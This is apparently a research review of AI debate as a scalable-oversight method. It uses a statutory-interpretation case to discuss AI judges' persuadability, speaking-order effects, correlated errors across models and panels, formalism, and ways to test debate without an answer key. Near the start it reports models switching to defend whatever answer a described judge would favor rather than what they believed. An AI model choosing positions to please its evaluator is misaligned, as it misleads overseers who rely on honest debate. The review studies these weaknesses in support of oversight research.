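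**Choosing a side.** Before some debates, a model could choose which answer to defend. The researchers told it that its goal was to persuade the judge, and described a judge who would probably disagree with its belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a judge described as vindictive. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

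These models seem to have chosen the answers they expected the judge to like. This matters for open debate, where the hope is that a debater who can choose an answer will choose the honest one. In a debate about *Yates*, a debater who knew that the judge was a textualist might defend the broad reading even if it would have told anyone else that the narrow reading was better. The experiment doesn't show whether switching like this makes a debater more likely to win, because the actual judge didn't play the person described and was told to be objective.

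All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Sincere debaters may also have won more often because the judge had similar beliefs, even if sincerity did nothing for their arguments. The judge picked the same answer to a question regardless of who argued for it 84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, and 85.9% when they took turns. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs probably played a large part in this.

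Some of the questions make this likely. One is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, and another is whether a judge should take a bribe. Most models will answer no to both, and a debater who has to argue for the bribe has a hard job whatever it believes. Dropping the questions on which a model wavered may also have removed many of the closest ones. The remaining questions have no official answer, but many aren't contested the way *Yates* is.

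This may also be why the choice of debater seems to matter less here than it did to some judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. An advocate has less influence on a judge who already has a firm view.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They also included attacks on the opponent more often.

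The models won more often with sincere arguments, but their insincere arguments were rated higher. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as some studies of people have found, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI models. An unpopular answer may also need more support, in which case a judge who rewards the more thorough argument may be rewarding the side with more difficulties to explain away. In *Yates*, Justice Ginsburg's argument for the narrow reading is far more elaborate than the appeals court's single paragraph for the broad one, but we can't judge from that alone which reading is better.

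### Who speaks last

When debaters took turns, the second could read the first's latest argument before replying, and the first could not answer the second's final statement. Carro and colleagues found that the judge significantly favored the second debater in five of the six model pairings. Each debater argued both sides of each question and went first at least once, so a difference in ability or an easier side doesn't explain the result.

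Debaters can avoid this advantage by writing their arguments at the same time, which also lets the experimenter swap the order in which the judge reads them. But Suttle and Lillis's advocates wrote without seeing each other's arguments, and eight of their judges still favored one position in the reading order. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, human judges seemed to favor whoever spoke first. The direction of the effect varies, so no single correction will work for every judge. It seems safer to run each debate in both orders, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and to be suspicious of the result if the verdict changes.

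Order also matters when AI models discuss a question among themselves. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selected because commenters disagreed about them most. The models discussed who was to blame, without a separate judge, until they agreed or had finished four rounds.

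When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, their first answers agreed on 66% of the dilemmas. In the rest of the discussion, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict on only 3% of the dilemmas, compared with 28% for Claude. But when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its answer, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

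GPT-4.1 therefore looked stubborn under one procedure and compliant under the other. AI judges that vote one after another could have the same problem, and their unanimous verdict might mostly reflect the first judge's opinion. Collecting the votes separately would prevent this.

### Influence is not accuracy

A judge's persuadability score doesn't show whether the judge decides cases well. Suppose GPT-5.1 wins 75% of its cases against GPT-4o before each of two judges. Both judges have a persuadability of 0.25, but one may be reaching better verdicts because of better legal arguments, while the other is swayed by confident prose. A score of 0 is just as ambiguous, because a judge who is always right and a judge who is always wrong would both get it.

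A judge should be open to persuasion, since a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But a judge who always sides with the better advocate penalizes the party with the worse one. Suttle and Lillis call the right balance "ultimately a political question" and don't claim that there is a correct score.

AI debate can avoid the unfairness by using copies of one model on both sides, which would remove the advantage GPT-5.1 had over GPT-4o. But the judge would still respond to whatever trait made GPT-5.1 more persuasive, and training would push both debaters toward that trait, whether or not it is a good one.

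The results show that many of these verdicts weren't considered verdicts. A judge has only one considered verdict in each case, the one that follows best play. If the judge decides for a party when GPT-5.1 represents it but against that party when GPT-4o does, at least one of those verdicts isn't the considered one. Theorems that assume best play don't apply to a debate that ends in any other verdict, even if the judge is ideal.

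### Better law or better style?

Judges may side with the stronger advocate because it makes better legal points, which is the charitable explanation. In *Yates*, for example, one advocate might notice Justice Alito's point about the verbs while its rival misses it. A judge who changes her mind after hearing that point is judging as she should. The sceptical explanation is that both advocates make the same points and the judge prefers the one that sounds better.

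Suttle and Lillis tested whether weaker advocates lose because they miss good points. They gave advocates the arguments from the real case, which should help the weaker ones catch up if that explanation is right. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

Suttle and Lillis then had an advocate argue against itself, giving the real arguments to only one side. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 before four judges each, and the better-informed side won more often in all eight matchups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as we would expect if the weaker advocate had more to learn. They calculate that eight wins out of eight would be very unlikely by chance, but the matchups all used the same 15 cases, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

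A comparison between countries also gives the charitable reading some support. AI models probably know more about American law than Irish law, and persuadability was lower for the Irish cases than for the American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. This could mean that judges recognize a strong legal argument better when they know the law. If they responded only to style, their knowledge of the law shouldn't matter. But there were only five cases from each country, and the Irish ones may just have been less evenly balanced. The differences among countries were statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 comparisons.

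The best evidence for the sceptical reading comes from two law graduates who read 180 pairs of arguments and said which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. The arguments in each pair were by different advocates for the same side of the same case. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't notice or didn't value.

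The graduates' ratings are an unreliable standard, however. They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, when two people choosing at random would agree on about 90. If trained lawyers agree so little about which of two short arguments is better, it is hard to say that an AI judge is wrong to prefer one of them, or to use such ratings to train a better judge.

As judges, four versions of the Qwen model favored whichever advocate made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the advocate who made fewer. Neither preference has much to do with the merits of a case. A debater trained against a Qwen judge might learn to pad its arguments, and one trained against Gemini might learn to leave points out.

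Suttle and Lillis also sorted the arguments by type: text, purpose, precedent, and how a reading fits the rest of the law. Arguments that relied mainly on text did better than the others, and those that relied mainly on purpose did worst. This fits with *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which found that GPT-4o judged formalistically, more like law students than like experienced judges.

Suttle and Lillis warn against concluding from this result that AI judges are textualists. An advocate may argue from purpose because the text favors the other side, so it may lose because its case is weak and not because it appealed to purpose. However, GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose less often than the other advocates did and was also the most successful, which suggests that the choice of argument made some difference. The labels are also uncertain, because an AI model assigned most of them and agreed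 with the researchers' reference labels on the main type of argument only half of the time.

The evidence supports a modest version of the charitable reading, that legal content has some influence on AI judges. Nobody has shown that it accounts for most of a strong advocate's advantage. When Suttle and Lillis gave weaker advocates better material, most of that advantage remained. Style could explain this, but strong advocates may also be better at choosing which points to make and explaining why they matter, which a lawyer would call good legal reasoning.

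### Human judges are persuadable too

Justice Harry Blackmun, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1970 to 1994, graded the lawyers who argued before him. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared his grades with the Justices' votes. A Justice was much more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had received the higher grade.

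This might only mean that good lawyers get good cases, or that a strong case makes a lawyer sound better. Ringsmuth, Bryan and Johnson (2013) came closer to measuring persuasion by looking at the positions that Blackmun and Justice Lewis Powell had taken before oral argument. In a significant minority of cases, the argument led a Justice to switch his vote, and high-quality lawyers played a central part in those switches.

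Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, added written briefs to the comparison, using software to score each brief's writing and counting the Supreme Court precedents it cited. The writing score had no significant association with the Justices' votes, but the number of precedents did. These results seem to suggest that Justices respond to law rather than polish, though a side with a strong case may have more precedents to cite, and software can miss much of what makes writing persuasive.

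We can't tell from these studies whether AI judges are more persuadable than human ones. The Supreme Court doesn't assign lawyers to sides at random, and it never decides the same case twice with the lawyers swapped. A fair comparison would give senior lawyers and judges the same cases and arguments as the 20 AI judges. Suttle and Lillis recommend such a study but note that it would take substantial resources. Without it, we don't know whether human judges side with the stronger advocate less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so 73% of the time.

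## What if debaters and judge miss the same things?

A judge can weigh only the points that a debater raises or the judge notices. In an AI debate, the two debaters are often copies of one model, and the judge may be a smaller model from the same company. If all three overlook the same word in a statute, nothing in the transcript will show that they missed it.

The argument for worrying about this is short:

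1. Debate exposes a flaw only if some debater notices it and the judge can recognize it.
2. Models with similar training tend to miss the same flaws.
3. So when the debaters agree, or one of them wins easily, there may still be a flaw that none of the participants could see.

Premise 1 mostly describes how debate works, although a judge may sometimes spot a flaw without help. Premise 2 is a claim about actual models that several research teams have tested. How much the conclusion matters depends on how often the debaters and judge miss the same flaws.

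Suppose nobody in a debate about *Yates* notices Justice Alito's point that "makes a false entry in" doesn't fit a fish. Alice cites the dictionary for the broad reading and wins easily. Or suppose Bob does raise the point, but the judge learned from much the same texts as Alice and dismisses it as trivial. Alice wins again, and the judge has no sign that anything went wrong.

This can happen even when everyone is honest. A debater facing an obfuscated argument at least knows that its conclusion is false, but here neither debater suspects anything. Letting Bob overwrite some of the judge's answers doesn't help, because he would have to know which ones are wrong. The theorems rule out the problem by assuming best play, since a perfect debater would have noticed the verbs.

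### Four percent or sixteen percent

Suppose that each of two models misses a certain kind of point 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means they miss points independently, and 1 means they always miss the same ones. At a correlation of 0.75, the chance that both miss a point is 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 16%.

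The value of a second opinion falls even more sharply. When one model misses a point, the other catches it 80% of the time if their misses are independent, but only 20% of the time if their misses have a correlation of 0.75. Testing each model separately would not reveal the correlation, because each misses 20% of points in both cases.

In an assigned debate, Alice has no reason to mention a point that hurts her case, so it doesn't matter whether she notices it. The judge will decide without the point if Bob, whom it would help, misses it and she also misses it when she reads the statute herself.

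Adding more layers of review has the same limitation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Similarly, an appeal from one AI judge to another protects the losing party only if the second judge can see what the first one missed.

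### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models will agree most of the time just because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They studied more than 350 models, using existing answers to multiple-choice exams from two public leaderboards.

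When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% of the time on the other. Guessing among the wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time on the first, where each question had three wrong options, and 13% of the time on the second, where most questions had more. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

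Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how much probability a model gives each option.

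Models may give the same wrong answer because they were trained similarly or because the question has one very tempting wrong answer. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will also appear to err together when they are all right. The cause of a real shared mistake doesn't change the debate's verdict, but it affects how to fix it, because a model with different training might choose the same tempting answer.

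Shared mistakes also affect how AI systems judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark, without an answer key, other models' answers to hard exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

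Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. A debate judge that is weaker than the debaters starts with this second problem. The debaters' arguments are supposed to correct the judge's mistakes, but they can't correct a mistake that both debaters share.

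Different models also make similar mistakes when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same events. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, without sharing any particular misconception. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

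### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent opinions a panel contains when its members make some of the same mistakes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the formula, n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said.

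The nine judges together gave only as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

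This task is closer to legal reading than an exam is, because the judges had to decide what a text implies. Kohli also deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so some of the panel's "errors" may be readings that a minority of competent readers would accept.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

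| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

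Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy. The three leading models are worth only 1.4 votes but have a much better record than the ten smaller judges, since a few shared mistakes can do less harm than many independent ones. Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the leading models were just failing on the hardest questions, but adjusting for how difficult the smaller models had found each question barely changed the correlation on this test.

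Voting adds little when the best judges share most of their mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had 16 small models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, given the reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, compared with 89.61% for the best jury of three.

Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which give probabilities for the permitted answers and write no reasoning. They then examined ordinary language models' verdicts on the cases that each decision model got wrong with the most confidence. Of those verdicts, 96.0% repeated one decision model's mistake and 86.5% repeated the other's. If the errors were independent, about half would have done so.

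One of the two decision models is a modified ordinary language model, so its design is less different than it sounds. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The AI judges would then all differ from the human ratings in the same direction, without having misread anything. Lawyers have many unwritten conventions too, and a model that had read only statutes and published opinions could miss them.

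### Does mixing model families help?

Using models from different companies is an obvious remedy with small measured benefits. On the leaderboard where models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised that figure by only about two percentage points. The models' accuracy had a larger effect than their developer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, because one model checking the other would then miss the error without any sign that the check had failed. They also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

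With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the rate of shared misses depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of its greater independence.

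Probing the models' internal activity didn't make their errors more independent either. The probes classified fewer shared falsehoods as true than the models did in their written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Interpretability might therefore expose a debater who hides a flaw, but it wouldn't help when the debater has never noticed the flaw.

Gorbett and colleagues also asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, so this check can reveal errors without an answer key. But it can't detect the error if two models both answer that 61 is larger and not smaller, because their answers are consistent.

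Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and smaller open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding the smaller models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, although the three most accurate models still did better by themselves on one of the two tests. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters and so may share few of their errors, though a weaker judge will also make many other errors.

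The debaters are harder to diversify. Two copies of one model are most likely to miss the same point, but using models from different companies would bring back the unfairness of unequal advocates. A developer could run the debate several times with different pairs, switching sides each time. This costs more, but it means more than one model examines each side of the case.

### AI judges follow the rules more closely

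All of these studies need an answer key to count errors. Contested readings have none, but we can still identify a shared miss if somebody later points out a consideration that no participant mentioned. It is much harder to say that models are wrong when they have considered everything and all lean the same way. One such lean is their tendency to decide cases formalistically, by applying legal rules and setting other considerations aside.

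Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a car accident in which a driver injured his passenger. Her pain and suffering and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law would cap damages for those losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap.

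Some participants imagined hearing the case in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others imagined hearing it in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied which of the two was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

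The human judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Sympathy did not sway GPT-5 or the human judges. Only older models that don't reason step by step followed the law less often than the human judges, and the difference was slight.

The models seem to have done better than the judges under Wyoming's rule, so it would be strange to call this a shared error there. South Dakota's standard gives a judge some discretion, so a judge who chose the other state may have been using that discretion rather than making a mistake. Posner and Saran add that legal realists, who emphasize what judges actually do, see some departures from formal rules as part of how the law develops. On that view, a court of only formalists would be missing something, even if it looked accurate.

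Posner and Saran's earlier experiment in *Judge AI* used a war crimes appeal in which the precedent favored either conviction or acquittal and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. They reran it 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 runs the models' decisions were closer to law students' than to federal judges'. GPT-4.1 was the exception. The defendant's character affected some newer models' decisions, but not all in the same direction. It did not affect Gemini 3 Pro's decisions, which were further from the human judges' than GPT-4o's had been.

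So formalism is common across models, and the newest reasoning models in these experiments show it strongly. But the experiments covered only two kinds of case, and neither was a close dispute about the meaning of a phrase. A preference for formal legal materials wouldn't settle *Yates*, because Justices Ginsburg and Kagan both relied on them.

Posner and Saran suspect that models learn from their training data an "official story" in which judges simply apply the law. In the original war crimes experiment, the human judges treated sympathetic defendants more leniently, but none mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A model trained on judges' written reasons would never learn about that influence. If Kagan was right that discomfort with harsh criminal laws was the real motive for the narrow reading in *Yates*, a model trained on Ginsburg's opinion would learn its arguments about nouns and headings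 but not that motive.

The explanation is only a hypothesis, but one test shows how a model can predict a consideration's effect on a judge and still not apply it in its own decisions. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how five fictional judges with different philosophies would decide the war crimes case, and it predicted that two would reverse the conviction. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. In the legal realist role, it gave policy reasons for the result the precedent already required.

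### When the wording changes the answer

AI models also have trouble identifying what ordinary people would take a phrase to mean. In the main experiment of *Prompting from the bench*, 15 models read 138 short insurance disputes and decided whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a "not", or asking whether the model agreed that the person had coverage.

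A consistent model would give the same decision all nine times, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that somebody is *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, models were consistent only a third of the time.

All 15 models show this instability, but their mistakes lean in different directions. When asked plainly whether the policy covered the loss, one small Llama model answered yes in all 138 disputes, and a larger one answered no in all of them. GPT-4 answered yes in 77, and most people did in 84. Models that lean in opposite directions don't share the kind of blind spot that matters most for debate, because one would at least reach the answer that the other misses.

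The wording of a question can sway both the debaters and the judge. Whoever writes the question chooses one wording for all of them, and that choice may favor a side before anyone has argued. Most of the models tested were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 is now old, so current models may be less easily swayed by wording.

Debate could correct some of the mistakes. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did. A debater for the insurance company could point out in one sentence that paint isn't water, and almost any judge could see why that matters.

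### What assigned sides can force out

The insurance dispute suggests that assigning sides can help with shared blind spots. Even if every model would favor the same reading when asked, a debater assigned the other reading has to argue for it, and may find arguments that no model would have produced unprompted. GPT-4o's predictions about the fictional judges support this, since the model could explain why a judge might reverse the conviction even though it never reversed the conviction itself.

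But an assigned debate covers only the readings named in the question. In a debate between the broad and narrow readings of "tangible object", nobody has to defend a third, such as one that covers a murder weapon but not a fish. If the people who write the question use an AI model to list the possible readings, the list may leave out the same readings that the debaters would miss.

The experimenter could instead assign results, asking one debater to argue that Yates is guilty and the other that he isn't. Those two positions cover every possible outcome, and each debater may use any reading that supports its side, including one the experimenter didn't think of. But unlike assigning readings, this doesn't guarantee that somebody will defend a particular reading, because a debater has to think of it first, and the debaters and judge may all miss it.

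A debater may also fail to find the best argument for the reading it is assigned. If assigned the narrow reading of Section 1519, it will probably mention the Enron scandal, because most commentary on the statute does, but it may miss the argument from the statute's verbs. Even if it makes that argument, a judge that leans the same way as the other debater may give it no weight. Similarly, when GPT-4o was told to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the sympathetic defendant's later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it.

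### Human judges have blind spots too

Another reply is that human courts face the same problem. All nine Justices who decided *Yates* had studied law at Harvard or Yale, although Ginsburg finished her degree at Columbia. The appeals panel in the case was unanimous, but five Justices rejected its conclusion. So a unanimous human panel can also make a hard question look easy.

People's errors do seem to overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions, while the nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favors people because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If most of them missed the same thing, Kohli would count their mistake as correct and mark any AI judge that avoided it as wrong.

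AI models may also have inherited some of their blind spots from us. Spiro compared the topics on which AI models' forecasts were too high or too low with the topics on which humans had made the same errors, using questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, but this rests on only five topics and narrowly misses statistical significance. If the correlation holds up, adding a human judge to an AI debate would correct fewer errors than one might hope.

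The main difference may be scale. Thousands of human judges decide cases, and a party who loses before one of them may find that the next sees the case differently, as Yates did. If all courts relied on a few similar models, an argument that those models undervalue could lose everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unqualified, so not all of them were rejected because of a shared mistake, but applying to 20 firms gave them far fewer than 20 separate chances.

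### When a ruling becomes a precedent

A shared error could also become harder to correct. Suppose an AI judge adopts the broad reading of "tangible object" after a debate in which nobody mentions the verbs. Alice cites that ruling in the next case, and if the judge follows precedents as faithfully as GPT-5 followed the rules about Kansas and Nebraska, she wins again. After twenty cases, she can make a stronger version of an argument Kagan made by truthfully saying that courts have consistently read the phrase broadly, even though all twenty rulings may depend on the same oversight.

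Training could have a similar effect if developers train new models on published rulings, including those by AI judges. The new models would then learn the broad reading as established law and be even less likely to look for an argument against it. Switching companies might not help, since different companies would probably use the same public rulings.

Shared mistakes are a special problem in law because precedent partly determines what the law is. On Hart's view, a doubtful case can become a plain one once courts have settled it. The broad reading might therefore start as an oversight and become correct, leaving lawyers no independent fact with which to show the mistake. Courts can overrule their decisions and Congress can rewrite a statute, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Publishing the losing side's arguments would help only if they included the point everyone missed.

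There is no direct evidence that AI rulings have entrenched an error in this way. The nearest evidence comes from Spiro, who looked for signs that AI models' biases had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward what AI models would have predicted, but this was explained by their also moving toward the eventual outcomes.

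The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. An AI judge that treats earlier rulings as binding has a much stronger reason to repeat them. Unlike a forecaster, it also won't see an outcome that proves them wrong.

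## How could debate over readings be tested without an answer key?

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but contested legal readings have no comparable answer key. Although the Supreme Court has ruled on "tangible object", its split vote doesn't show that the losing side misread the statute. To test AI debate on contested readings, researchers can score verdicts against a stand-in for the right answer or run tests that need no right answer.

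### What courts decided

The easiest substitute for an answer key is the court's majority decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used it to score three AI models on their 500 appeals cases with split decisions. GPT-4o sided with the winning party 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time. Similar training could explain that agreement, as could case summaries that accidentally favored one party.

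A good lawyer should do slightly better than chance on this test, because the winning side probably had somewhat better arguments. But a model that has learned the later law should also tend to side with the court, even if the dissent was right at the time, because each decision moved that law toward the winner.

The majority can also depend on who is on the court. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) predicted each Justice's vote from the other Justices' votes in the same case, ignoring what the case was about. These predictions were more accurate than those of legal experts, who had to forecast without knowing any votes, and those of algorithms that used the content of the cases. The voting blocs seemed most stable in 5–4 decisions, the ones a researcher would pick as contested.

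The statistical model in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) correctly predicts 70.2% of the Court's decisions over almost two centuries, although always guessing "not reversed" would be right about 60% of the time. Such predictions would be useful to a client deciding whether to settle, but predicting how judges behave doesn't show whether they read statutes well.

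Another problem with old decisions is that an AI model may have read them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that had to forecast a 2018 appeals ruling on a Social Security claim from what people knew in December 2017. Given only a hint about the date, the model described the actual ruling and gave the claimant no chance of winning. With later information blocked, a 15% chance was a reasonable estimate.

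Researchers can avoid this by using decisions that courts issued after a model's training ended. The outcome can still leak if the summary of the facts comes from the judgment, because a judge who has already decided a case may describe its facts differently. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found models using such cues in UK employment cases, though they did nearly as well after training on data without those cues. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on European decisions they could have seen in training, so memory may not always matter much. But a new decision with no leaks is only the opinion of the judges who heard the case.

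A later reversal may not be much better evidence of the right reading, even though a higher court has had more time and more argument. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that a court above the Supreme Court, if there were one, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. A court may also change its mind because the world has changed. In 1911, the Supreme Court read the ban on restraints of trade as always forbidding a manufacturer from setting minimum resale prices. It overruled that decision in 2007, by five votes to four, mainly because economists had come to think minimum resale prices could help competition. Since the words of the statute hadn't changed, the 2007 decision would not clearly show that a 1950 debate favoring the 1911 reading had reached the wrong answer.

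### What lawyers and ordinary readers think

A panel of lawyers could decide each question instead. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that comparing AI answers with lawyers' answers is of limited use, because lawyers may give different answers. Researchers often measure agreement with the statistic kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two law graduates who compared arguments for Suttle and Lillis had a kappa of only about 0.11.

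Replacing the lawyers with AI models, which agree more, is risky because their agreement can make the labels look far more reliable than they are. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy study in which people and models labeled the same items. The human raters had a kappa of 0.17 with each other, while two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60.

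Lawyers' agreement is more useful for choosing cases than for scoring them. If twenty lawyers independently give the same answer, the question is probably settled, and a debate that reaches a different answer is probably wrong. If they split ten to ten, the question is contested, and their votes can't serve as an answer key.

To test a claim about ordinary meaning, a researcher can survey ordinary people. Chief Justice Roberts suggested during one oral argument that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. *Prompting from the bench* takes its human answers from a similar survey, in which 1,338 people judged insurance disputes and could answer "can't decide". GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view 83% of the time, but only after the researchers used the same survey to choose the best cutoff. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority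 61% of the time.

With about 30 survey answers per dispute, the margin of error is around 18 percentage points, so a 60–40 split could easily come from an evenly divided population. Surveys are even harder to use for business contracts. *Generative Interpretation* (2023) notes that sophisticated parties don't take surveys or will game them, and that someone answering for a $5 gift card is unlikely to study a twenty-page policy.

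A survey also covers only one part of a legal question. If most people had said that a fish is a tangible object, Justice Ginsburg could have accepted the result and kept her reading, because her argument was about context.

### Planting an error

Researchers can create a known right answer by putting a mistake into the materials. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) does this with citations. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model must choose the holding (the legal ruling) that belongs there. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

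Six ordinary language models picked a holding in 38–86% of the questions that had no correct one. Four decision models, which write no text, did so in 30–61%. The most cautious decision model also answered "none" on 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for every language model. Demir reports these two errors separately because a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "none" only makes a lawyer search again.

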